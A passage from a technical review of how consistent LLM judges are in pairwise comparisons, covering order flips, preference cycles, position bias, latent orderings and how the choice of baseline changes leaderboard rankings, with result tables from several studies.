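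All thirteen judges in the main test did worse on the hard set. Intra-pair instability, Sage's measure of order flips, ranged from 0.072 to 0.279 on the easy set and from 0.250 to 0.573 on the hard one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable on both. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.502 on the hard set, about the same as picking winners by coin flip.

Sage's second measure is the number of verdicts per question that would have to change to fit a ranking. Subtracting 15 times the instability from it leaves the part that can't be explained by flips. The table shows this remainder for four of the judges and for the study's human baseline.

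| Judge | Instability, easy set | Instability, hard set | Changes needed, hard set | 15 × instability, hard set | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 4.079 | 3.750 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 6.700 | 6.540 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 7.756 | 6.900 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 8.869 | 8.595 | 0.27 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 6.523 | 4.980 | 1.54 |

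For all thirteen models, flips account for 89% to 98% of the changes needed on the hard set. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the largest excess and GPT-5-Chat the smallest. On the easy set, the excess is below 0.1 for every model except Claude 3 Haiku, where it is about 0.25.

The excess also varies by subject. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, it is 0.77 in mathematics and at most 0.42 in any other category, even though this judge flips least in mathematics. This is possibly because several solutions to a problem may be equally correct, which makes ties more likely, and ties can contradict one another even when they are stable.

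A small excess does not prove that a judge is otherwise coherent, because flips can hide cycles. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C in both orders, but picks whichever of A and C comes first. When C comes first, the three verdicts form a cycle. Changing that one verdict removes both the flip and the cycle, so the excess is zero. A judge that flips often also has few triples in which all three pairs are stable. If flips were independent, about 42% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's triples on the hard set would be stable, but only 8% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Llama's excess may therefore be small because it had few opportunities to show a contradiction.

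### The human baseline

Feng and colleagues also had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 of the questions. The students' instability was 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard set, where it almost equalled that of Qwen3-235B, the third most stable of the thirteen models. On the hard set, the students' judgments needed 6.523 changes per question to form a ranking. Six of the models needed fewer. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard.

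The human figure of 0.332 is not directly comparable with the models' figures. To stop people from remembering their earlier answers, the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators. The human figure therefore measures how often two people disagreed, while a model's figure measures how often one judge disagreed with itself. Giving the two orders to two different models would be a closer comparison.

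Pooling can also explain why the human excess, at 1.54, is larger than any model's. One person may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even though each has a coherent ranking. The baseline is useful for anyone who plans to train or test a judge on pooled human labels, since those labels contain such conflicts. It does not estimate how often a single careful person's verdicts form a cycle.

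### Verdicts that survive a swap

If most incoherence comes from order flips, verdicts that stay the same in both orders should be nearly free of cycles. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles at about a tenth of each article's length, then asked four judges to pick the better summary in each pair. They ran all the comparisons twice, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after.

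The judges changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order of the summaries was reversed. The researchers then kept only the triples in which the same summary won in both orders for all three pairs. Of the 800 triples for each combination of judge and layout, 117 to 365 remained. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples in any combination contained a cycle, and four of the eight combinations had none. In total, 13 of the 2,032 remaining triples contained a cycle.

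Guessing would not produce such a low rate of cycles. A judge that flipped coins would keep the same winner on half of its pairs, so an eighth of its triples would survive, and a quarter of those would be cycles. The surviving verdicts must therefore reflect something steadier than chance, which could be quality or a bias that doesn't depend on position. The small samples make the measured rate imprecise. Zarei and colleagues note that finding no cycles among 117 triples is compatible with a true rate near 2.5%.

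Xu and colleagues' older data fit the same pattern. With the closest trio of models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences for all three pairs stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped on 217 of the 805 instructions. Its preferences were contradictory on only one of those 217 instructions, compared with 67 of the remaining 588.

A low cycle rate among stable verdicts doesn't mean that the judge applies a single scale. Chawla and colleagues found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which can occur without any cycles, in every model and dataset they tested.

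### The same judge under different methods

GPT-4o-mini appears in three of these studies, which helps separate the effect of the judge from that of the method. In Gupta and Kumar's round robins, 1.3% to 2.6% of its triples were cycles, depending on the criterion. Zarei and colleagues found no cycles among its surviving triples, but it flipped on 28% of pairs when the article came first and on 46% when the summaries did. In Sage, it flipped on 16% of pairs in the easy set and 50% in the hard one. Depending on which of these results an evaluator reports, the same model can look almost perfectly coherent or no better than chance.

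Apart from how researchers count contradictions, the gap between the answers probably affects the rate most. Brocai and Becker could measure this gap because they had human ratings for every text. On the reading excerpts, GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 34% of pairs in the quarter with the closest human ratings, and on 4% in the quarter with ratings furthest apart. A test that mixes strong and weak answers will therefore give a lower rate than one that compares similar answers, even with the same judge and prompt.

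Pokharel and colleagues found that the cycle rate stayed roughly constant as lists grew, as shown by a levelling off in the coefficient of consistency, in rankings of homeless households and emergency patients. The previous section showed that the rate should fall quickly if each new item extends the range of quality, but additional cases from the same population probably just fill in the existing range. They also found that a Llama model had the fewest cycles, while a Qwen model's rankings changed least between runs.

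Larger judges usually contradict themselves less, but Wang and colleagues found that the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was more consistent than the 27-billion version. The prompt can matter as much as the model. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to reason before giving its verdict, it contradicted itself on 153 of the 805 instructions for the closest trio, up from 68, even though it became less sensitive to the order of the answers.

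A brief literature search in December 2026 found no cycle rates for the leading companies' newest and largest models. The newest judges with known rates are GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and rates for small models may not apply to large ones. The trend in older studies suggests that stronger judges will flip less when answers clearly differ in quality, but it offers little guidance for near-ties, where even Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped on a quarter of pairs.

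The table below lists the main results. The last column gives the rate for a judge that picks a winner at random in every call, if the method determines that rate.

| Study | Judges | What the researchers counted | Rate | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions with a contradiction, near-even probabilities treated as ties | 4.0–8.5% | not fixed |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Same | 20.9–22.9% | not fixed |
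| Xu and colleagues | Both | Strict cycles, no ties | 0.3–2.9% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, coherence only | Strict cycles, share of triples | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, all criteria | Articles with at least one cycle in 56 triples | 33–67% | almost 100% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Strict cycles, possibly among testable triples only | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% | 25% or 50% |
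| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o | Sets of four with a contradiction, flips treated as ties | 7.2%, 11.7% | 94% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o | Sets of five, same rule | 15.2%, 24.3% | almost 100% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six small models | Strict cycles, flips treated as ties | 0% | 3% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six small models | Contradictions with two ties, same rule | 3.6–29.3% | 38% |
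| Feng and colleagues | Thirteen models | Order flips, easy set and hard set | 7–28%, 25–57% | 50% |
| Feng and colleagues | Twenty people | Pairs on which two people disagreed, easy set and hard set | 15%, 33% | 50% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four models | Order flips | 24–53% | 50% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four models | Strict cycles among triples that survived a swap | 0–1.7% | 25% |

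## Why the cycles arise

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for cycles. A judge may err at random when two answers are almost equally good. It may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. It may weigh different criteria for different pairs. Or it may act as if it had several rankings, each internally consistent, and follow a different one from call to call. More than one explanation can apply to the same judge, but they predict different results when an evaluator repeats a prompt or swaps the order of the answers.

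| Explanation | If the evaluator repeats the same prompt | If the evaluator averages both orders | Where cycles should fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Verdicts vary, and cycles fade as repeats accumulate | Helps only as an extra repeat | Near-ties |
| Position bias | Nothing changes | Strict cycles vanish if the bias is constant | Near-ties |
| Changing criteria | The same cycle returns | The cycle remains | Answers with different strengths, even if one is better overall |
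| Several latent orderings | Verdicts vary, but a cycle can remain in the averages | The cycle can remain | Answers that the orderings rank differently |

### Random error on near-ties

A judge that can measure quality only roughly will make most of its mistakes on answers of similar quality. If three answers are equally good, its choices are random, and as the differences in quality grow, its cycle rate falls towards zero. If random error causes the cycles, they should therefore be concentrated among near-ties. Xu and colleagues found this pattern when they used GPT-4-Turbo to compare models that were close in quality and models that were far apart.

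Position bias also predicts this pattern, so the pattern is not enough to show that random error causes the cycles. The order of the answers can decide a verdict only when the difference in quality is too small to decide it.

The word "random" is also misleading for many of these experiments. Xu and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token. Shaik and colleagues also switched randomness off, and found that repeating a prompt changed none of their judges' verdicts. An error that recurs on every repeat is a fixed reaction to the details of the prompt, so an evaluator can't average it away by asking again. Rewording the prompt might help, since new wording should produce different errors.

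Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that noise can't explain the inconsistencies they found. They studied models' preferences between states of the world, not between answers. They took 100 statements, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and had models choose between every version and 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers A to B, and a stronger version A+ to A, should also prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+, the three choices form a cycle. For each pairing of a statement with an unrelated one, they checked whether the statement's share of wins ever fell from a weaker version to a stronger one. Averaged over 16 model configurations, it never fell in 59.5% of cases. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the stronger one about 97% of the time.

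Ajayi and colleagues give two reasons to rule out noise. The models chose decisively, with win shares near 0 or 1 rather than one half. Failures were also concentrated in contested subjects. Among models with reasoning switched off, 38% of cases about personal freedom passed the test, compared with 68% of those about "life and species".

Neither reason is conclusive. These trials also ran at temperature zero, so ten repeats of a prompt will mostly agree even if the model's preference is weak. A win share near 0 or 1 shows that the choice survived a swap of the two options, but not that the model had a strong preference. Noise on near-ties would not spread evenly across subjects, because a model probably faces more close calls on questions where its training text is contradictory. The test is also strict, since one lost trial out of 20 can be enough to fail a case.

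### Position bias

Xu and colleagues measured how much the order of the answers sways a judge on each instruction. For each of the three pairs of answers, they measured how much the judge's preference probability changed when the two answers swapped places, then added the three changes to get a total between 0 and 3. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share of instructions that produced contradictory preferences rose steadily with this total.

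How position bias leads to a contradiction depends on how the evaluator combines the two orders. Suppose answer A is better than B by d, measured in Bradley–Terry units, and whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of b. The judge then prefers A with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(d + b))) when A comes first, and 1/(1 + exp(−(d − b))) when A comes second.

The average of the two is exactly one half when d is zero, and it rises with d. The averaged preference therefore always favors the better answer, however large the bonus, so a constant position bias can't produce a strict cycle once the evaluator averages both orders.

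It can still produce contradictions that involve ties. If the bonus is 2, A is better than B by 0.2, and B is better than C by 0.2, then the averaged preference is 0.521 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.542 for A over C. Xu and colleagues would record that A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, because only 0.542 falls outside their tie band.

Most of the contradictions in their main results seem to be of this kind. On the closest trio of models, at least 45 of GPT-4-Turbo's 68 contradictions depended on the tie band. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had a much stronger position bias, at least 152 of 168 did. A constant bias can explain all of these, but the strict cycles require another explanation, perhaps a bias that varies from pair to pair.

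Zarei and colleagues found that the bonus varies at least with the layout of the prompt. When DeepSeek-V3.1 saw the news article before the two summaries, it chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. When the summaries came first, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article, so most judges switched the position they favoured when the layout changed. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first, and for GPT-OSS-120b with the summaries first the difference was only 1 percentage point.

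Zarei and colleagues interpret position as a fallback that a judge uses when it finds no difference in quality but has to name a winner. Length seems to have played a similar role before they controlled it. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs in the original drafts, and 57% once the summaries were similar in length.

If judges use position as a fallback, they should flip mainly on pairs that are hard to tell apart. Zarei and colleagues measured how similar the summaries in each pair were by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The average similarity was 0.876 for pairs on which the judge flipped and 0.868 for pairs on which it was consistent, a negligible difference. They suggest that all the pairs were so alike that position could have decided any of them. That is possible, but it also means that this measurement doesn't support the fallback explanation.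 Similar wording is also a poor guide to equal quality, since two summaries can differ by one false claim. Brocai and Becker used human ratings, which are a better guide, and their results did fit the expected pattern.

Another result from Zarei and colleagues suggests that the lack of a quality signal only partly explains the bias. They repeated the comparisons but let the judge call the summaries equal. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 used this option on only one of 1,200 pairs, but its flip rate on those pairs rose from 53% to 70%. The summaries were the same, so the strength of the bias depends on the instructions as well as on how close the answers are in quality.

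Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause of intransitivity, because some contradictions remain on instructions where none of the three preferences flipped. The evidence is thin, since the plain prompt produced only one such contradiction on the closest trio. Such contradictions were more common with some variants of the prompt, with 10 in 181 when the judge had to reason first, follow a checklist and consider declaring a tie.

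A low rate on stable instructions doesn't prove that position bias caused the other contradictions either. Judges are most likely to change their verdict when the order is swapped if the two answers are nearly tied, so a filter that removes these reversals also removes most of the pairs on which random error would cause cycles. A better comparison keeps the instructions the same and changes only the treatment of order. Averaging over both orders, instead of showing each pair in one random order, cut GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44%. The reduction was smallest for the three most closely matched models, where contradictions were most common. Position bias evidently contributes to the problem, but most of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions on closely matched models remained after this correction.

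### Criteria that change between pairs

A judge with no noise or position bias can still produce a cycle, depending on how it combines several criteria. Suppose it scores three answers on accuracy, clarity and completeness. A gets 3, 2 and 1 points, B gets 1, 3 and 2, and C gets 2, 1 and 3. In each comparison, the judge prefers the answer that wins on at least two criteria. B beats A on clarity and completeness, A beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats B on accuracy and completeness. These verdicts form a cycle, even though each answer totals 6 points. The judge in the earlier example, which ignored small gaps, would produce the opposite cycle from these scores.

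Such cycles can arise even when one answer is clearly better. If A's accuracy rises from 3 to 9, A totals 12 points and the others 6 each, but counting the criteria each answer wins still puts B above A, because that rule ignores the size of a win. Random error and position bias, by contrast, would produce few cycles in that situation.

Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that people can behave in a similar way. In his best-known experiment, students chose between gambles with prizes from $4.00 to $5.00, and the larger the prize, the lower the chance of winning, from 11/24 down to 7/24. Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Students who followed the pattern he expected preferred the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours. When they compared the two extremes, they could easily see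 the difference in chances and chose the better odds. Choosing a slightly larger prize at each step therefore led them to a gamble they liked less than the one they started from. He found similar cycles when students compared fictitious college applicants.

The students followed a reasonable rule of ignoring small differences on one criterion and deciding by another. But Tversky chose his eight participants from a larger group because they had shown signs of intransitivity in a first session. The experiment therefore shows that such cycles are possible but not that they are common, and later researchers have disputed whether it shows even that they are possible, as discussed earlier.

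Feng and colleagues ran the most direct test for model judges. They suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, which they call "situational preference". To prevent this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Order flips fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to form a ranking fell by 11.0%. They conclude that judges have strong situational preferences and that explicit rubrics reduce them.

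The result is good evidence that a fixed rubric reduces order flips but little evidence about cycles, because fewer flips alone would lower the number of changes needed per question. Among the study's judges, Qwen3-4B had an instability of 0.388 on the hard set and needed 6.078 changes per question. We estimate that flips account for 15 × 0.388 = 5.82 of these, which leaves 0.26. If a rubric improved both measures by the reported percentages, the instability would be 0.326 and the number of changes 5.41. Flips would then account for 4.88 and leave 0.53, about twice as much as before.

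So if both percentages describe the same judge, the contradictions that flips can't explain would have increased. The same holds for the scores of all thirteen judges in the main test. One benign explanation may be that flips had hidden some contradictions, which became visible when the verdicts settled. Either way, the test doesn't show that changing criteria cause cycles.

Xu and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same idea, giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of yes-or-no questions that it had written in advance for each instruction. On the closest trio, contradictions fell from 68 to 64 and strict cycles stayed at 23. When the judge also had to reason before its verdict, the checklist increased contradictions from 153 to 177. The researchers suggest that the checklists were too coarse to capture subtle differences, and that reasoning leads the judge to apply its own criteria, which conflict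 with the list. Both explanations are plausible, but a checklist also has no rule for weighing its items against one another. A judge that counts how many items each answer wins can still produce the cycle in the example above.

### Several orderings in one model

In the last explanation, the disagreement is inside the model. Suppose a judge acts as if it had three rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and picked one at random for each call, with equal chances. A ranks above B in the first and the last, so the judge prefers A to B two thirds of the time. It also prefers B to C, and C to A, two thirds of the time each. Each ranking is coherent, but the average preferences form a cycle, as they can when a group of people votes.

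If a judge makes a separate call for each of the three pairs, its verdicts form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. Random guessing would produce cycles less often, and keeping to one ranking for all three pairs would never produce them.

A mixture of rankings can't explain every cycle. Any ranking of three answers agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Over many calls, the three probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 2:

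p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

The equal mixture reaches this limit. If a judge makes each of the three choices 90% of the time, the sum is 2.7, which no mixture of rankings can produce, so the criterion must depend on which two answers the judge is comparing. Repeated calls can therefore distinguish this explanation from changing criteria, if the evaluator leaves randomness on.

Chawla and colleagues tested for latent orderings in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair from a set of 50 items. Two tasks had correct answers and asked which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected human answers to such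 dilemmas.

They first asked whether a single ordering of the items, plus noise, could explain the choices. To simulate such a judge, they fitted a curve that predicts the probability of each choice from the gap between two items' average win rates. The curve could take any shape as long as it never decreased as the gap grew. The real models violated strong stochastic transitivity significantly more than the 1,000 simulated data sets did.

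The researchers then repeated the test within each combination of prompt wording and presentation order, so that neither could cause the effect. The excess remained significant in every reported case, but its size varied greatly. The average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine and by only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With 19,600 triples per task, the test can detect departures too small to matter in practice. It also relies on an approximation that works best when the items' underlying scores are close together.

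Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings. For each call, the model picks ordering k with probability π_k. With probability α_k it tosses a fair coin, which allows for cases where a language model says it is choosing at random. Otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ordering's own scores, θ:

P(i beats j) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k)/(1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))]

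They report an effective number of orderings, which accounts for each ordering's weight. Two equally weighted orderings count as 2, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as about 1.4. An asterisk in the table marks fits the researchers consider unreliable because the estimation did not settle properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
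| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

On the Moral Machine, the orderings are sometimes easy to interpret. The largest group of human choices, 59%, fits an ordering that spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Another 26% fit the reverse, which spares doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering, which resembles the larger group's. Gemma 3 12B has two, and neither resembles either human ordering.

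The orderings for city populations and half-lives reflect confusion rather than values, so not every latent ordering is a legitimate point of view. For example, Denver is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two of its orderings, which have a combined weight of 41%, and 41st out of 50 in its main one.

It is harder to tell whether the additional orderings are real. Chawla and colleagues hid some of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden choices. In most cases, it predicted them at least as well as a single ordering did. The improvement was largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and there was little or none on jokes and city populations. They attribute the small gains to choices on those two tasks being close to a single ordering. But by their own counts, five of the seven models have more than one and a half orderings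 on jokes, and four have more than two on populations, so the extra orderings seem to add little on those tasks. In simulations, the method was also worse at recovering five orderings than fewer, so the values near 5 are the least certain.

Gemma 4 31B shows the limits of the explanation most clearly. The method infers only one ordering for this model on three of the four tasks, but the earlier test rejects a single ordering with independent noise on those same tasks. The model's violations there must have another source, such as criteria that depend on the pair or errors that are related across comparisons. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish related errors from several orderings, and that they have no evidence for the inferred orderings beyond the models' choices. They claim only that models behave as if they had these orderings.

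### Few cycles but many violations

These results seem to conflict with those of Zarei and colleagues, who kept only verdicts that survived a swap and found almost no cycles among the remaining triples. Chawla and colleagues kept all verdicts. For a judge with three equally likely rankings, though, the filter would raise the share of cycles. If the judge drew a new ranking for each call, about 17% of triples would survive the filter, and 52% of those would be cycles, because each pair's more common verdict is more likely to survive. At temperature zero, if the judge always gave the more probable verdict, every triple would be a cycle. The judges in the summary study clearly did not behave this way.

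The difference in measures explains more. The judge in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, violates strong stochastic transitivity, yet its more probable verdicts form a ranking. Zarei and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero where they could, and a judge that always gives its more probable verdict would not show this violation. Chawla and colleagues left randomness on and sampled each choice repeatedly, which made such violations visible.

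The tasks also differed, since four summaries of one article, all of similar length, leave less room for values to conflict than 50 moral dilemmas do. Both studies can be right, because a judge may be almost free of cycles in everyday comparisons while its probabilities still don't fit any single scale. The low cycle rate matters more to someone who needs only the winner of each pair, and the violations matter more if scores are being fitted to the probabilities.

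### Are stronger judges more coherent?

If near-ties and position bias cause most cycles, more capable models should produce fewer, because they can detect smaller differences and rely less on position. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found this trend in 23 models. The models chose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The share of cycles among sampled triples fell sharply as models scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and dropped below 1% for the largest models. The researchers took this as a sign that coherent values emerge as models grow.

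*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) repeated the test on 20 newer models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to choose one of two tasks and start on it. When the tasks were Quora questions, cycles were again rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67.

Part of this trend comes from position bias. Each pair appeared in a random order, so a model that favoured one position would produce cycles for that reason alone. When the researchers left out the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation on Quora questions weakened to −0.60. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, only 13 models remained and the correlation was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. The researchers prefer the results for all 20 models because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. Those results are a fair description of behaviour, but the filtered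 results are more useful for explaining why cycles decline. The filtered results are less certain because so few models remain and because leaving out mostly weak ones narrows the range of capability.

Ajayi and colleagues, who took their statements from Mazeika and colleagues' collection, found no such trend. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed their test in 54.1% of cases, compared with 41.3% for the larger GPT-5.4 and 25.3% for the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, passed in 60.0%. These scores are difficult to compare because a model also passes if its win share stays the same for all seven versions of a statement, as happens when it always prefers one subject to another and ignores the details. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on, and the flattest curves. It may be more coherent than the other models, or just less sensitive to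 the differences that the test varies.

All three studies concern what models prefer for themselves or for the world, and a model with inconsistent preferences of that kind could still judge answers well. The evidence from judges is similarly mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the tests by Feng and colleagues, but GPT-5-Chat flipped more often than Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, on both the easy and the hard set. Jahan and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o was more coherent than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

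Reasoning before choosing helps some judges and hurts others. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, it raised GPT-5.4-nano's pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2%, above that of the full GPT-5.4 without reasoning. But it raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate by only 4 percentage points and lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120b became a more consistent judge as they increased its reasoning effort. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to reason first, it changed its choice less often when the answers swapped positions, but it contradicted itself more across pairs. Reasoning may reduce the influence of position while giving the judge more criteria, which it applies differently from one pair to the next, but nobody has tested this directly.

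## Automated evaluation: when cycles change a leaderboard

The case against automated leaderboards has four steps:

1. A leaderboard compares every model with one fixed baseline and ranks the models by their win rates against it.
2. This is valid only if the judge's preferences are transitive.
3. Model judges violate transitivity.
4. Therefore the ranking depends on which model serves as the baseline.

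Xu and colleagues made this argument about AlpacaEval, whose ranking does change with the baseline. But cycles probably explain little of that change, and several prominent leaderboards no longer rank models this way.

### What a fixed baseline assumes

Comparing models against a fixed baseline can be unreliable even without cycles, because the ranking can depend on which model is the baseline. Suppose that, over many questions, a judge prefers model A to B 52% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. These win rates contain no cycle, since A beats B and both beat C. A ranks above B when B is the baseline, because A scores 52% and a model scores 50% against itself. But B ranks above A when C is the baseline, because B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time.

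Every baseline ranks the models in the same order only if, whenever model A beats model B directly, A also does at least as well as B against every other model. This condition is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity, applied to overall win rates.

The condition can fail even when the judge ranks every set of answers correctly. If the models have different strengths, the leaderboard can be cyclic, just as the average preferences of a judge that switches between three rankings can be. This happens if a third of the questions are about code, where A gives the best answers, followed by B and then C; a third are about mathematics, where the order is B, C, A; and a third are about writing, where it is C, A, B.

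### Twenty baselines, twenty rankings

Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only four models held the same position in all 20 rankings, and an average of 61% kept their position between any two. Yet the overall win rates contained no cycle when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders.

The "subtle violation" described earlier shows how the choice of baseline can change a ranking. GPT-4-Turbo ranked above GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus was the baseline, although the two were level in a direct comparison. AlpacaEval's published leaderboard, which uses GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline, puts GPT-4o ahead with a 51.3% win rate.

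The 20% and 61% figures make the rankings look less stable than they are. If one model climbs five places, five others each drop one, and all six count as having changed rank. Many models were also nearly tied. On AlpacaEval's leaderboard, seven of the 19 neighbouring pairs among these models are less than 1 percentage point apart, while the standard error of a win rate over 805 instructions can reach 1.8 points. A perfectly coherent judge would probably reorder some of these pairs too. Xu and colleagues did not simulate such a judge, so their figures don't show how much of the movement intransitivity caused.

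### How averaging hides cycles

A cycle on one instruction gives each of the three models one win and one loss. Cycles in opposite directions cancel out, and even cycles that all run the same way have little effect if they are rare. If all 23 of GPT-4-Turbo's strict cycles on the closest trio of models had run A over B, B over C, and C over A, C would have 23 wins over A. It would overtake A only if A had won less than 51.5% of the other 782 instructions.

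Xu and colleagues' soft non-transitivity deviation, which measures departures from the Bradley–Terry model, is lower when results are averaged. For GPT-4-Turbo, it was between 0.11 and 0.14 on single instructions but only 0.0004 for the overall win rates of the 20 models. For win rates near one half, 0.0004 corresponds to a gap of 2 to 3 percentage points between the observed and predicted rates. When the researchers averaged less, by keeping one randomly chosen call per comparison, the deviation rose to 0.00054.

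*HumorRank* (2026) uses a full round robin on two benchmarks to rank language models by how funny their output is, a question on which tastes might be expected to conflict. It also found no cycles among the models' overall results with either of its judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, although the two disagreed on 17% of individual comparisons.

Averaging removes errors that vary from question to question, but it can't remove a bias that goes in the same direction on most questions. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers from 4,000 battles on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. They then used Kendall's correlation to compare each judge's ranking of nine models with the ranking from the human votes. This correlation is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the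 share that are in opposite orders.

The correlation with the voters' ranking was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so each put 2 of the 36 pairs of models in a different order from the voters. For GPT-6 Luna it was 0.17, or 15 pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge least affected by the order of the answers, yet its correlation was only 0.67. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, it did not settle on the voters' choice for 8 of the 23 pairs with a clear human winner. The votes record what users liked, so Haiku's verdicts were not necessarily more correct than Opus's. But replacing the judge can change the order of a leaderboard far more than a few cycles can.

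### Uninformative baselines

Some baselines give poor rankings even if the judge is coherent. On any one question, a baseline separates two models only if they get different verdicts against it. Suppose ten models' answers rank above the baseline's and ten rank below. The verdicts then separate 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 pairs. If the baseline beats all 20 models, the verdicts separate none.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 models on the 750 questions of Arena-Hard-v2.0, another benchmark that uses a fixed baseline. It used each model in turn as the baseline and compared the resulting ranking with the one from a full round robin by the same judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.90. It was highest (0.96) when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking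 model, and lowest (0.82) when it was o3, the best model in the set. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions, so with o3 as the baseline, those questions did not help rank the others.

The number of pairs a baseline separated accounted for about 59% of the variation in these correlations. The researchers also estimated that, with o3 as the baseline, a benchmark needs 1,372 questions to tell two models apart when one does better on 55% of the questions that separate them. That is nearly twice as many questions as Arena-Hard has. They therefore recommend a mediocre baseline, though benchmark designers often choose a strong one.

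### Round robins

Xu and colleagues propose replacing the baseline with a round robin and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's. They also tested both methods with length control, which statistically adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. The last column of the table is calculated from Kendall's correlation. Spearman's correlation, the other measure, compares the models' rank numbers.

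| Method | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval with length control | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin with length control | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

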